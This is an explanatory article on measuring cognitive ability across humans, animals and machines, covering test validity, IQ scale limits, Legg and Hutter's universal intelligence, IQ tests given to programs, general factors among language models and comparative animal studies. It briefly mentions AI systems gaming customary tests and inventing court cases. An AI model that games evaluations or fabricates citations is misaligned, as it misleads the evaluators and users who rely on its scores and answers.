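# General measures of cognitive ability for humans, animals and machines, and what they tell us about AI

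## What a measure for any kind of system must do

A general measure of cognitive ability is a procedure for scoring any system that takes in information and acts on it, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Psychologists have given people standard intelligence tests since 1905, and comparative psychologists have adapted tests of memory and learning to many other species. Since the late 1990s, a fairly small group of researchers has tried to build measures that cover people, other animals and machines. People, crows and language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text) all solve problems, and these researchers want to know whether one scale can measure them all.

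A common scale would let researchers compare systems that have never taken the same test. It would also show how fast AI is improving, in a unit that stays the same when an old test becomes too easy. The most ambitious use would be to predict from a system's score how well it will do at a task it hasn't yet been given.

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) had in mind systems as varied as humans, dogs, flies, robots, and programs with no body, such as chatbots. They considered using a separate test for each kind of system, as psychologists do for children and adults. This works when the test-takers differ mainly in age, but not when they differ in their senses, speed and surroundings. Giving a machine a human test doesn't solve the problem either, because some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks, which people once regarded as hallmarks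 of intelligence but which are trivial for a computer.

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits. Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2012), in *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals*, proposed extending it into a "universal psychometrics". This would cover the "machine kingdom", their term for any individual or collective, whether artificial, biological or hybrid. They followed the proposal with a journal article, *Universal psychometrics* (2014). Universal psychometrics is still more a research programme than a finished instrument. In the preface to *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) listed among the open questions whether IQ tests are valid for arbitrary machines and whether intelligence can be defined in purely computational terms. He also observed that the new kinds of systems game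 the customary tests.

### What makes a test score good

A test is a sample of behaviour. The tester sets some tasks, applies a scoring rule, and treats the result as evidence about something wider than those tasks. For example, a tester may use twenty sums to assess arithmetic ability in general.

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the tester repeats the procedure. A psychologist can check it by retesting the same people some days later, or by splitting a test into halves and seeing whether both halves rank people alike. Low reliability limits how useful a measure can be, because a score that changes a lot from day to day cannot predict much.

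A measure must be valid as well as reliable. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If an examiner marks every paper with the same faulty answer key, the scores may be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) ties validity to a specific interpretation of the scores for a given use, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A sheet of sums may be a fair test of whether a ten-year-old is ready for harder mathematics, but not of whether a pocket calculator is, even though the calculator would get every sum right.

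Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins, and its results predicted children's performance at school. Psychologists usually express the strength of this relationship as a correlation, which runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the score accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent. For AI systems, the natural outcome to predict is performance in real use, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines predictive criterion validity for AI tests in those terms.

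AI researchers have mostly measured their systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and have often skipped this checking. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) applied the psychologists' criteria to 445 benchmarks for language models. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of these benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly less than half came with no reported justification or evidence of validity. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. That seems too strong a conclusion from these figures, because a benchmark without validation may still measure the right thing. But we would lack a reason to believe that it does, and making the benchmark more reliable would not supply one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model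 evaluations* (2026) treats leaked test questions and labelling errors as threats to reliability, and points out that reliable benchmarks are not the ultimate goal.

### Relative scores, and where IQ runs out

A norm-referenced score, such as "faster than 90 percent of the runners in the club", gives a subject's place within a tested population. A criterion-referenced score, such as "runs ten kilometres in forty minutes", states what the subject can do, regardless of who else has taken the test. Both scores can describe the same runner, but only the norm-referenced score changes if ten faster runners join the club.

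Scores also differ in which arithmetic makes sense for them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the operations used to create them. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only an order. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has equal units and a true zero, so it makes sense to call one thing twice another. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal units but an arbitrary zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

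Stevens placed intelligence scores on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence. He warned that averages of ordinal scores can mislead, but conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results from them. For example, suppose system A scores 1 and 9 on two tasks and system B scores 4 and 5. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Replacing every score with its square root keeps the order on each task, but A's average becomes 2 and B's about 2.12, which puts B ahead. If the scores convey only order, there is no reason to prefer one average over the other.

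IQ is the best-known norm-referenced score. It was originally a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped this quotient, which never suited adults. A modern test publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks the raw scores, and maps each rank onto a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. If z is a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations, then IQ = 100 + 15z. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

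Because the score encodes a rank, each IQ above the mean corresponds to a rarity:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

About 8 billion people are alive, so the top scorer among them would have a rarity of 1 in 8,000,000,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. On a normal curve, that much area lies beyond roughly 6.3 standard deviations. At 15 points per standard deviation, this person would score about 95 points above the mean of 100, near IQ 195. Far above that, the scale has no defined meaning, because scores represent rarity among people and nobody is rarer than the top scorer. Putting z = 10 into the formula still gives an IQ of 250, but that figure describes one person in about 10²³ and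 depends on the shape of the curve where no data exist. Real tests reach their limit at much lower scores. In a publisher's sample of 2,000 people, the top scorer would be around IQ 149, and any higher score is an extrapolation.

Adding machines to the population would not fix the IQ scale. Legg and Hutter objected that some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the distribution would keep shifting as technology advanced. A program's IQ would drop whenever a better program came out, even though the program had not changed. There is also no obvious way to count the population, since a developer can run a million copies of one program. For these reasons Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has doubted that anyone could infer from a vastly superhuman IQ what a system could do.

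The main justification for combining many subtests into a single IQ score is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman summarised these positive correlations as a general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. Many psychologists now picture abilities as a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below. But *g* describes how scores vary together across a population, so a single system has no *g* by itself, and the estimate depends on which tasks the tester includes. Scores from crows or programs might show a different pattern of correlations, or hardly any correlation. Interpreting a machine's IQ like a person's also assumes measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two different groups.

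### Agents, environments and rewards

A measure for all systems must describe testing without assuming that the system has hands or eyes or knows English. Legg and Hutter took their description from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and responds to the agent's actions. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

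Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the environment tosses both coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player keeps the coins, a reward of one dollar, if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the fallen coins are the observation. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each other result a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, while one that guesses at random earns about 33 cents.

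If the tester now biases both coins so that each lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in 32 percent. The agent that keeps guessing 1 earns an average of 32 cents a round, while an agent that counts heads and switches to guessing 2 will soon average 64. The tester can tell the agent that learns from the one with a fixed habit by their total rewards, without looking inside either.

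The totals also depend on how long the test runs. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36. The second catches up after 640 rounds and is ahead from then on.

A tester cannot explain a task to a dog, or to a program that does not understand language, so the test uses rewards instead of instructions. Animal researchers have long used food as a reward. Relying on rewards makes the results somewhat ambiguous, because an agent that earns little may have found the task too hard or may never have worked out what the task was.

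### Complexity without a population

Human tests usually measure an item's difficulty by how many people fail it. A measure meant to apply beyond humans must base difficulty on a property of the task that does not depend on who has tried it. Several researchers have used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

A string of a trillion 0s has very low complexity, because a very short program can print it with a loop. A string of a trillion binary digits generated by coin tosses, such as one that starts 1110101100001, almost certainly has no pattern to exploit. The shortest program for it is then roughly a print instruction followed by the string itself, which is about a trillion bits long. Most strings are like this second one. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than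 one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

Program length depends on the reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language the program is written for. If we switch from machine U to machine V, some fixed program q makes V imitate U, and putting q in front of any program for U gives a program for V that does the same job. The switch therefore adds at most the length of q to any string's complexity. Legg and Hutter regard this constant as small for reasonable machines. If q is 1,000 bits long, it is negligible for the trillion coin tosses. But it could exceed the complexity of two 30-bit strings and reverse their order, which is a problem because test items tend to be short. A more basic limitation is that no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so any practical test has to use an approximation or a substitute.

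Ordinary intelligence tests also favor simpler rules. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Kolmogorov complexity gives a numerical measure of simplicity, and Legg and Hutter used it to weight each environment in universal intelligence, their score for an agent's expected reward over all computable environments.

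A task's complexity differs from its difficulty, which is how hard it is to solve. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment where actions and observations are related in such intricate ways that describing it takes a long program. The environment is still easy to solve because it gives the agent the maximum reward whatever it does, even if it does nothing.

### The difficulties that recur

With these tools a researcher can define a score for any agent on paper. Getting a meaningful number out of a real person, animal or program is harder, and the same obstacles turn up in one attempt after another:

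- Every system needs an interface through which it can take in the task and respond; people assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, recount.
- Motivation can pass for ability, because a system that does not care about the reward will score as badly as one that cannot do the task.
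- Speeds differ so much that a time limit which suits an animal would rule out a plant, and some biologists now credit plants with a kind of cognition.
- The choice of tasks tends to favour whoever designs the test; rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, and a human designer might never think of using smell.
- Combining several tasks into one score means weighting them, and a different set of weights can put a different system on top.
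- Scores need some contact with real outcomes, and outside human schooling and work it is often unclear which outcome should count: if the number of offspring were the standard, Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

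## IQ tests and factor scores applied to machines

The easiest way to score a machine is to give it a test that already works for people. Programmers have tried this since the 1960s, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric-analogy questions from intelligence tests. In a 2003 experiment, a very simple program did about as well as an average person on such tests, which is a good reason to distrust machines' scores on them.

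### A student project with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described a Perl program of about 960 lines, written as a third-year undergraduate project that took up a quarter of a semester's work. They had noticed that most IQ questions come in a few standard formats. The program checks a question for a fixed pattern of words, such as "What is the next number in the sequence", and then applies a rule written for that format. For a number series, it checks whether the terms form an arithmetic progression (7, 10, 13, 16), a geometric progression (3, 6, 12, 24), a run of squares or cubes, or one of a few other patterns. For a word puzzle, it searches a list of 25,143 words. If the puzzle is to find two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it tries the possibilities against the list and finds *de*, for *made*, *fade* and *charade*.

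The program took twelve tests, and its IQs ranged from 59 to 112.5, with an average of 96.27. It averaged about 105.5 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and about 78 on the other four, so the overall average depends heavily on which tests Sanghi and Dowe picked. The program did well where the questions were mostly mathematics and pattern recognition, and badly where they needed general knowledge or an understanding of language.

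The program also had help. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a form it could read. It could not attempt questions involving pictures, matrices, compass directions or "odd one out", so they gave it the average score from random guessing on these, which is a quarter of a point when there are four options. The program still had to work out the answers to the retyped questions, such as the next number in a series.

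A person who can continue a number series can usually also follow an argument, learn a card game, and answer the same question when it is reworded, so a few series questions can indicate a much wider range of abilities. The Perl program could do none of those other things, and even a small change in a question's wording could make it fail. A system can therefore pass a test that is valid for people without having the ability the test measures in them.

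### Detterman's challenge and the reply

In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering program built by IBM, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who studied human intelligence, thought the win left open how closely Watson's intelligence resembled ours. In *A challenge to Watson* (Detterman, 2011), he offered to have experts construct a new battery of tests that would give any computer an IQ. The challenge had a lower level, at which programmers could supply data and add algorithms for organising it afterwards. At the higher level they had to finalise every algorithm before the computer received any data, and the computer had to organise the information itself, as people do. Detterman would count a machine as truly intelligent only if it passed at the higher level.

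In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2003), Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed defining the whole field of AI as the building of systems that score well on tests. They expected readers to find this absurdly narrow, and replied that some intelligence tests are much richer than people think.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied to Detterman in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They agreed that IQ tests were a better measure of AI than chess or *Jeopardy!*, and more informative than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Detterman had doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon, but they pointed out that a student had more or less done so eight years earlier. Psychologists could assemble a battery of tests that the Perl program would fail, but programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to replace the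 battery. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. CAPTCHAs distinguish people from current software, but they are not considered intelligence tests.

Their other objection was that there is no agreed population of machines. Without one, psychologists cannot work out how difficult an item is for machines or how strongly it correlates with *g* (its *g* loading). Figures from human test-takers don't apply to machines. Series completion has a high *g* loading in people, yet a few hundred lines of Perl can do it, while reading distorted letters takes people almost no thought, but most software of the time could not do it. A programmer could even write a machine that solves every item that is hard for people and fails every easy one.

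Later headlines gave machines very different IQs. Gizmag reported that a program built by Claes Strannegård's group in Gothenburg, which specialised in number sequences and matrices, scored 150. MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result: advanced AI machine matches four-year-old child's score* (2015) covered a different system on a different test. Test publishers build separate tests and norms for each age group. A machine has no age, so the tester must choose which age group to compare it with, and that choice changes the IQ.

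### When the same score means different things

Psychologists meet a milder version of this problem whenever they give a test to a new group of people. They write the score on one item as

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the person's ability, λ is the loading (how much the score rises with each unit of ability), α is the intercept (the expected score at ability zero) and ε is random error. Measurement invariance holds if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. In this formula, that means the same loading, intercept and spread of error in both groups.

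Suppose a mathematics problem is written in English and marked out of 10, and ξ is mathematical ability in standard deviations from the average. Native speakers score X = 6 + 2ξ + ε, where ε is random error. People who read English as a second language lose two marks to the wording, so they score X = 4 + 2ξ + ε. When ξ = 1, native speakers score 8 on average and second-language readers score 6. A tester who applies the native speakers' formula to that 6 will infer an ability of 0, which is one standard deviation too low, or 15 points on an IQ scale.

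Different loadings are a more serious problem. Suppose that for some population of programs X = 9 + 0.2ξ + ε. Programs with abilities of −1 and +1 will average 8.8 and 9.2, which the native speakers' formula converts to abilities of 1.4 and 1.6. Both programs appear well above average, and the real gap of two standard deviations shrinks to 0.2. Adding two marks would fix the language problem, but adding a constant can't fix this one because the item's score hardly responds to the ability.

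In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, a personality questionnaire 100 times and checked the items' loadings. In a sample of 470 people, an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so that trait accounted for 36 percent of the variation in answers. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6 percent. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items, so there was no variation to analyse. This is a clear illustration but weak evidence about ability tests, because the questionnaire measures personality and the study compares 470 different people with 100 runs of one model, where differences between runs are largely noise.

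### Should testers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should not use human tests to measure traits in AI systems. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They want researchers to work out which traits distinguish AI systems, then build and validate tests for those. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, suggest candidate traits such as calibration (whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to suggestion, though these would need the same evidence of reliability and validity as any others.

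There is still a decent case for giving machines human tests. Somebody who wants to know whether a system can do school algebra can learn a lot from a school algebra exam, because a problem counts as solved whatever process produced the answer. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can help show what models can do. They also accept computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument that fixed tests have driven progress by ranking models. In image recognition, models kept roughly the same order when researchers rebuilt the test from new pictures, even though each model's accuracy changed considerably.

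So the dispute is mainly about what a score implies beyond the tasks on the test. When a person passes a bar exam, we assume many things the exam didn't check, such as that they won't invent court cases. AI systems have invented cases, and US courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing them. A model's score on a human test can support the claim that it answers questions of that kind. To claim more, a tester needs evidence from models, not evidence of how well people with the same score do at work.

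### Language models on IQ-style tests

Developers have routinely published their language models' results on university entrance and professional exams alongside human score distributions, and researchers have given models the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight models answered every item correctly on a 50-item test of acquired knowledge. The paper calculates that the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 10¹²⁰ and calls the result "measurement theatre". But the calculation only rules out random guessing. A more ordinary explanation is that the questions were too easy for the models, or that they had seen the answers before. Either way, a perfect score places a model above the top of the test but can't show how far above, and it can't rank the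 eight models.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can distort an IQ score quite badly because IQ tests are short. A model that can really solve half the items on a 40-item test should score about 20. If it has memorised the answers to 12 items and solves half of the remaining 28, it will score 26. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 6, those six extra marks add 15 IQ points.

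Scores also depend on presentation. Sühr and colleagues cite work showing that changing the order of the answer options can lower a model's accuracy, and that models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results drastically. With matrix puzzles, a tester can show the model a picture or describe the shapes in words. A description may solve part of the puzzle for the model, because whoever wrote it has already decided which features matter. Sanghi and Dowe worried about this when they left out picture questions.

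For these reasons, readers learn little from a bare statement that a model has an IQ of 130. It would be more useful to know how many new, unpublished items the model solved, in what format, and how much the result changed when the tester reworded them.

### A general factor among models

Researchers can also ask whether AI models have something like a *g* of their own, without comparing them to people. They treat each model as a subject and each benchmark as a test. They correlate every pair of tests across the models, then find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, which is called the first principal component. Factor analysis is a similar method that excludes the variation specific to each test.

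If there are p tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for a share of (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variance. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 60 percent. With five uncorrelated tests it is still 20 percent, so a share means little unless we know how many tests were used.

The best-known study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed the many near-copies, which left 591. All the correlations among 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in people.

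Part of that gap is an artefact of test length. Tests for models can contain thousands of items, which makes them more reliable, and more reliable tests correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63. All twelve tests were verbal or mathematical, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed. The structure that Ilić and Gignac had predicted, with four abilities under the general one, did not fit. After trying several alternatives on the same data, they settled on the general factor plus one factor for knowledge and reading.

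Other studies have found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reviews two earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues (2023) and Ruan and colleagues (2024).

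| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different methods. Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, but they had only 29 models and their solution fitted the data poorly.

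A general factor can be strong even when the models do poorly on the tests. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the models averaged 18 percent on a set of grade-school math problems. The factor was strong because models that did badly on one test tended to do badly on the others.

### Does a common factor mean a common ability?

Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Among children of the same age, most of that correlation disappears. AI models have at least two obvious counterparts to age: release date and size.

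Krakauer controlled for release date by fitting a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark and keeping only how far each model stood above or below it. The first component still explained 77 percent of the variance, down from 90 percent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The mean correlation across 19 reasoning and language tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

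So neither date nor parameter count explains the whole factor, but both are crude measures of how much training a model has had. Two models of equal size may have learned from text that differs greatly in amount and quality, and none of these studies controlled for that.

Suppose that more training makes models better at nearly everything. One could then call the factor a mere proxy for scale, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* does, or say that scale produces a general ability, much as schooling might. The correlations are the same under both descriptions, so even a perfect control for training wouldn't show which one is right.

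Test scores can correlate even if no general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about people in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. This explanation fits language models well, because developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has absorbed more of the text will have picked up more of the small skills.

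The size of the leading factor can depend on the scoring scale. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance when the analysis used raw percentages. After a transformation that stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the range, the leading factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The thesis attributes the loss of the dominant factor to its new statistical model, which includes a term for the size of the language model. But a version with the stretched scores and no size term gave almost the same split, so the stretching probably explains most of the change.

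Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks in the period ending in March 2024, and only 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But the newest group contained only four models. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance, and one unusual model can change its share a lot. Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

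He also removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. This follows largely from the arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities. The general factor weighted all five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero, and five quantities under that constraint have a mean correlation of about −0.25 if they vary equally. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing code (0.53).

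An experiment, unlike more leaderboards, might show whether models have one general ability or many overlapping skills. Developers can change a model's training and test it again, more freely than anyone can with a child. If extra training on law raised only a model's law score, that would be evidence against a single underlying ability. If it also raised the model's chemistry and code scores, on questions that shared no content with the legal texts, the case for a single ability would be much stronger.

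## Comparing animal species, and giving animal tests to AI

Comparative psychologists, who study how behaviour differs between species, have been trying to measure animals' cognitive ability for over a century. They can't give a crow an IQ test, and a task that makes sense to a monkey may not make sense to a crow. To get round this, they have either measured an animal's body, usually its brain, as a stand-in for ability, or given many species the same set of tasks.

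### Brain size and neuron counts

Raw brain weight puts elephants and whales far above people. Large animals have large brains partly because they have more body to run, so in 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed dividing an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for a mammal of its size. The result is the encephalisation quotient:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. The exponent is 2/3 because a body's surface area grows as the 2/3 power of its volume, and the constant 0.12 makes the average mammal score about 1. For a person with a 1,350-gram brain and a 65-kilogram body, 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of about 194 grams, so the person's EQ is 1,350/194, or about 7.

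If the same person gains 30 kilograms, the expected brain weight rises to 250 grams and the EQ falls to 5.4, although the person's mind hasn't changed. The formula also ranks some species oddly. A capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain and a 3-kilogram body has an EQ of 2.8, while a gorilla with a 500-gram brain and a 120-kilogram body has an EQ of 1.7, even though great apes generally do better than monkeys in laboratory tests. Deaner and colleagues (2007) found that overall brain size, not EQ, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates.

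Counting neurons seems more direct than measuring brain size, since neurons process information and their density varies a lot between species. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but its forebrain has about as many neurons as the cortex of some monkeys with much heavier brains. But the ranking depends on which neurons researchers count. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons and a person about 86 billion, though nearly all the elephant's are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. In the cerebral cortex, people have about 16 billion and elephants under 6 billion. Researchers usually prefer the cortical count, partly because it gives the ranking they expected, so it is hardly independent evidence for that ranking. Even the cortical count doesn't always rank people highest, since one estimate for the long-finned pilot whale is 37 billion.

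### Two large behavioural comparisons

Brain measures need to be checked against behaviour. In *The evolution of self-control*, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches it being moved to another. It makes an error if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube by reaching round to the open end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal makes an error if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

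Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social groups predicted little. Species with more varied diets also did better, particularly among primates. But the pattern can reverse within a species. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study in which the pheasants that did badly on such tasks had broader diets.

The brain-size result has held up poorly for birds, and MacLean's team tested very few bird species. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three species match great apes, although a chimpanzee's brain weighs roughly eighty times as much as a jackdaw's. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a similar result for a songbird. A reanalysis of MacLean's data, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, found that only monkeys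 and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task, and that the link with brain size was significant only in them. It concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. The evidence for that is thin, because the analysis included only three bird species and one rodent species, and a real ability could easily go undetected in so few.

There is also some doubt about what the tasks measure. Both require an animal to hold back a movement, which is different from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for the larger reward but have done poorly on the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether this is because the task is a poor measure of that ability.

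Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested far fewer species on many more tasks in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007). They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution and following someone's gaze.

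| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

Averaging the two halves would give the children 71 percent and the chimpanzees about 51, and would hide their tie on the physical half. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected to the social half because the children had a parent in the room and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes dealt with a human. An ape might follow another ape's gaze more readily than a human's.

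### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail took this sort of objection to its extreme by proposing that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence at all, in kind or in degree. This became known as his null hypothesis. When one species solves a problem and another fails, the failure may come from contextual variables, such as poor eyesight, a response that is hard for the animal to make, too little hunger or a reward it doesn't much want. Unless the experimenter rules these out, the result is not evidence of a difference in intelligence.

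How well rats do on a test can depend heavily on which sense it uses. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, rats got a reward if they responded to an odour that differed from the previous one. They needed nine or ten sessions to learn this. When the experimenters introduced eight new odours, the rats reached 80 percent correct within a single session, so they had learned something about "different" that did not depend on particular smells. Smell gives rats the advantage that Legg and Hutter mention, so a tester who used only coloured lights could easily have concluded that rats are bad at abstract relations, when their main difficulty is with the lights.

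Research on object permanence in dogs, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, has a similar history. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) presents it as a warning to AI researchers, because early experimental designs obscured the ability and later studies with several independent measures suggest that dogs have it.

The most detailed case concerns pigeons. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews experiments in which an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must then choose which of two shapes matches it. The experimenter trains the animal on a few stimuli and then switches to new ones. Monkeys applied the matching rule to the new stimuli, while pigeons in the early studies mostly did not.

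Pigeons did much better when they had to peck the sample twenty times before the choices appeared, probably because the delay made them treat the sample as a separate thing. They also needed three training stimuli instead of two. Two stimuli give only four possible displays, so a pigeon can memorise the right response to each. Three give twelve (three samples, two wrong alternatives for each, and two left-right arrangements), which makes the rule more worth learning. After both changes, the pigeons' transfer matched that of monkeys in a comparable study, and neither species carried the rule over to a pair of entirely new shapes.

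A test can also overstate an animal's ability. Suppose an animal learns that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, and the tester then offers B and D, which it has never seen together. Colombo and Scarf describe how the animal could usually choose B without logical inference. A random third of the time, it treats BD as the familiar pair BC and picks B. Another third of the time, it treats BD as CD, where it has learned to avoid D, and again picks B. Otherwise it guesses. It would therefore choose B in 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 of trials, or 83 percent, which is close to what many animals score. At least one invertebrate with about 0.001 percent as many neurons as a human brain has also passed this test.

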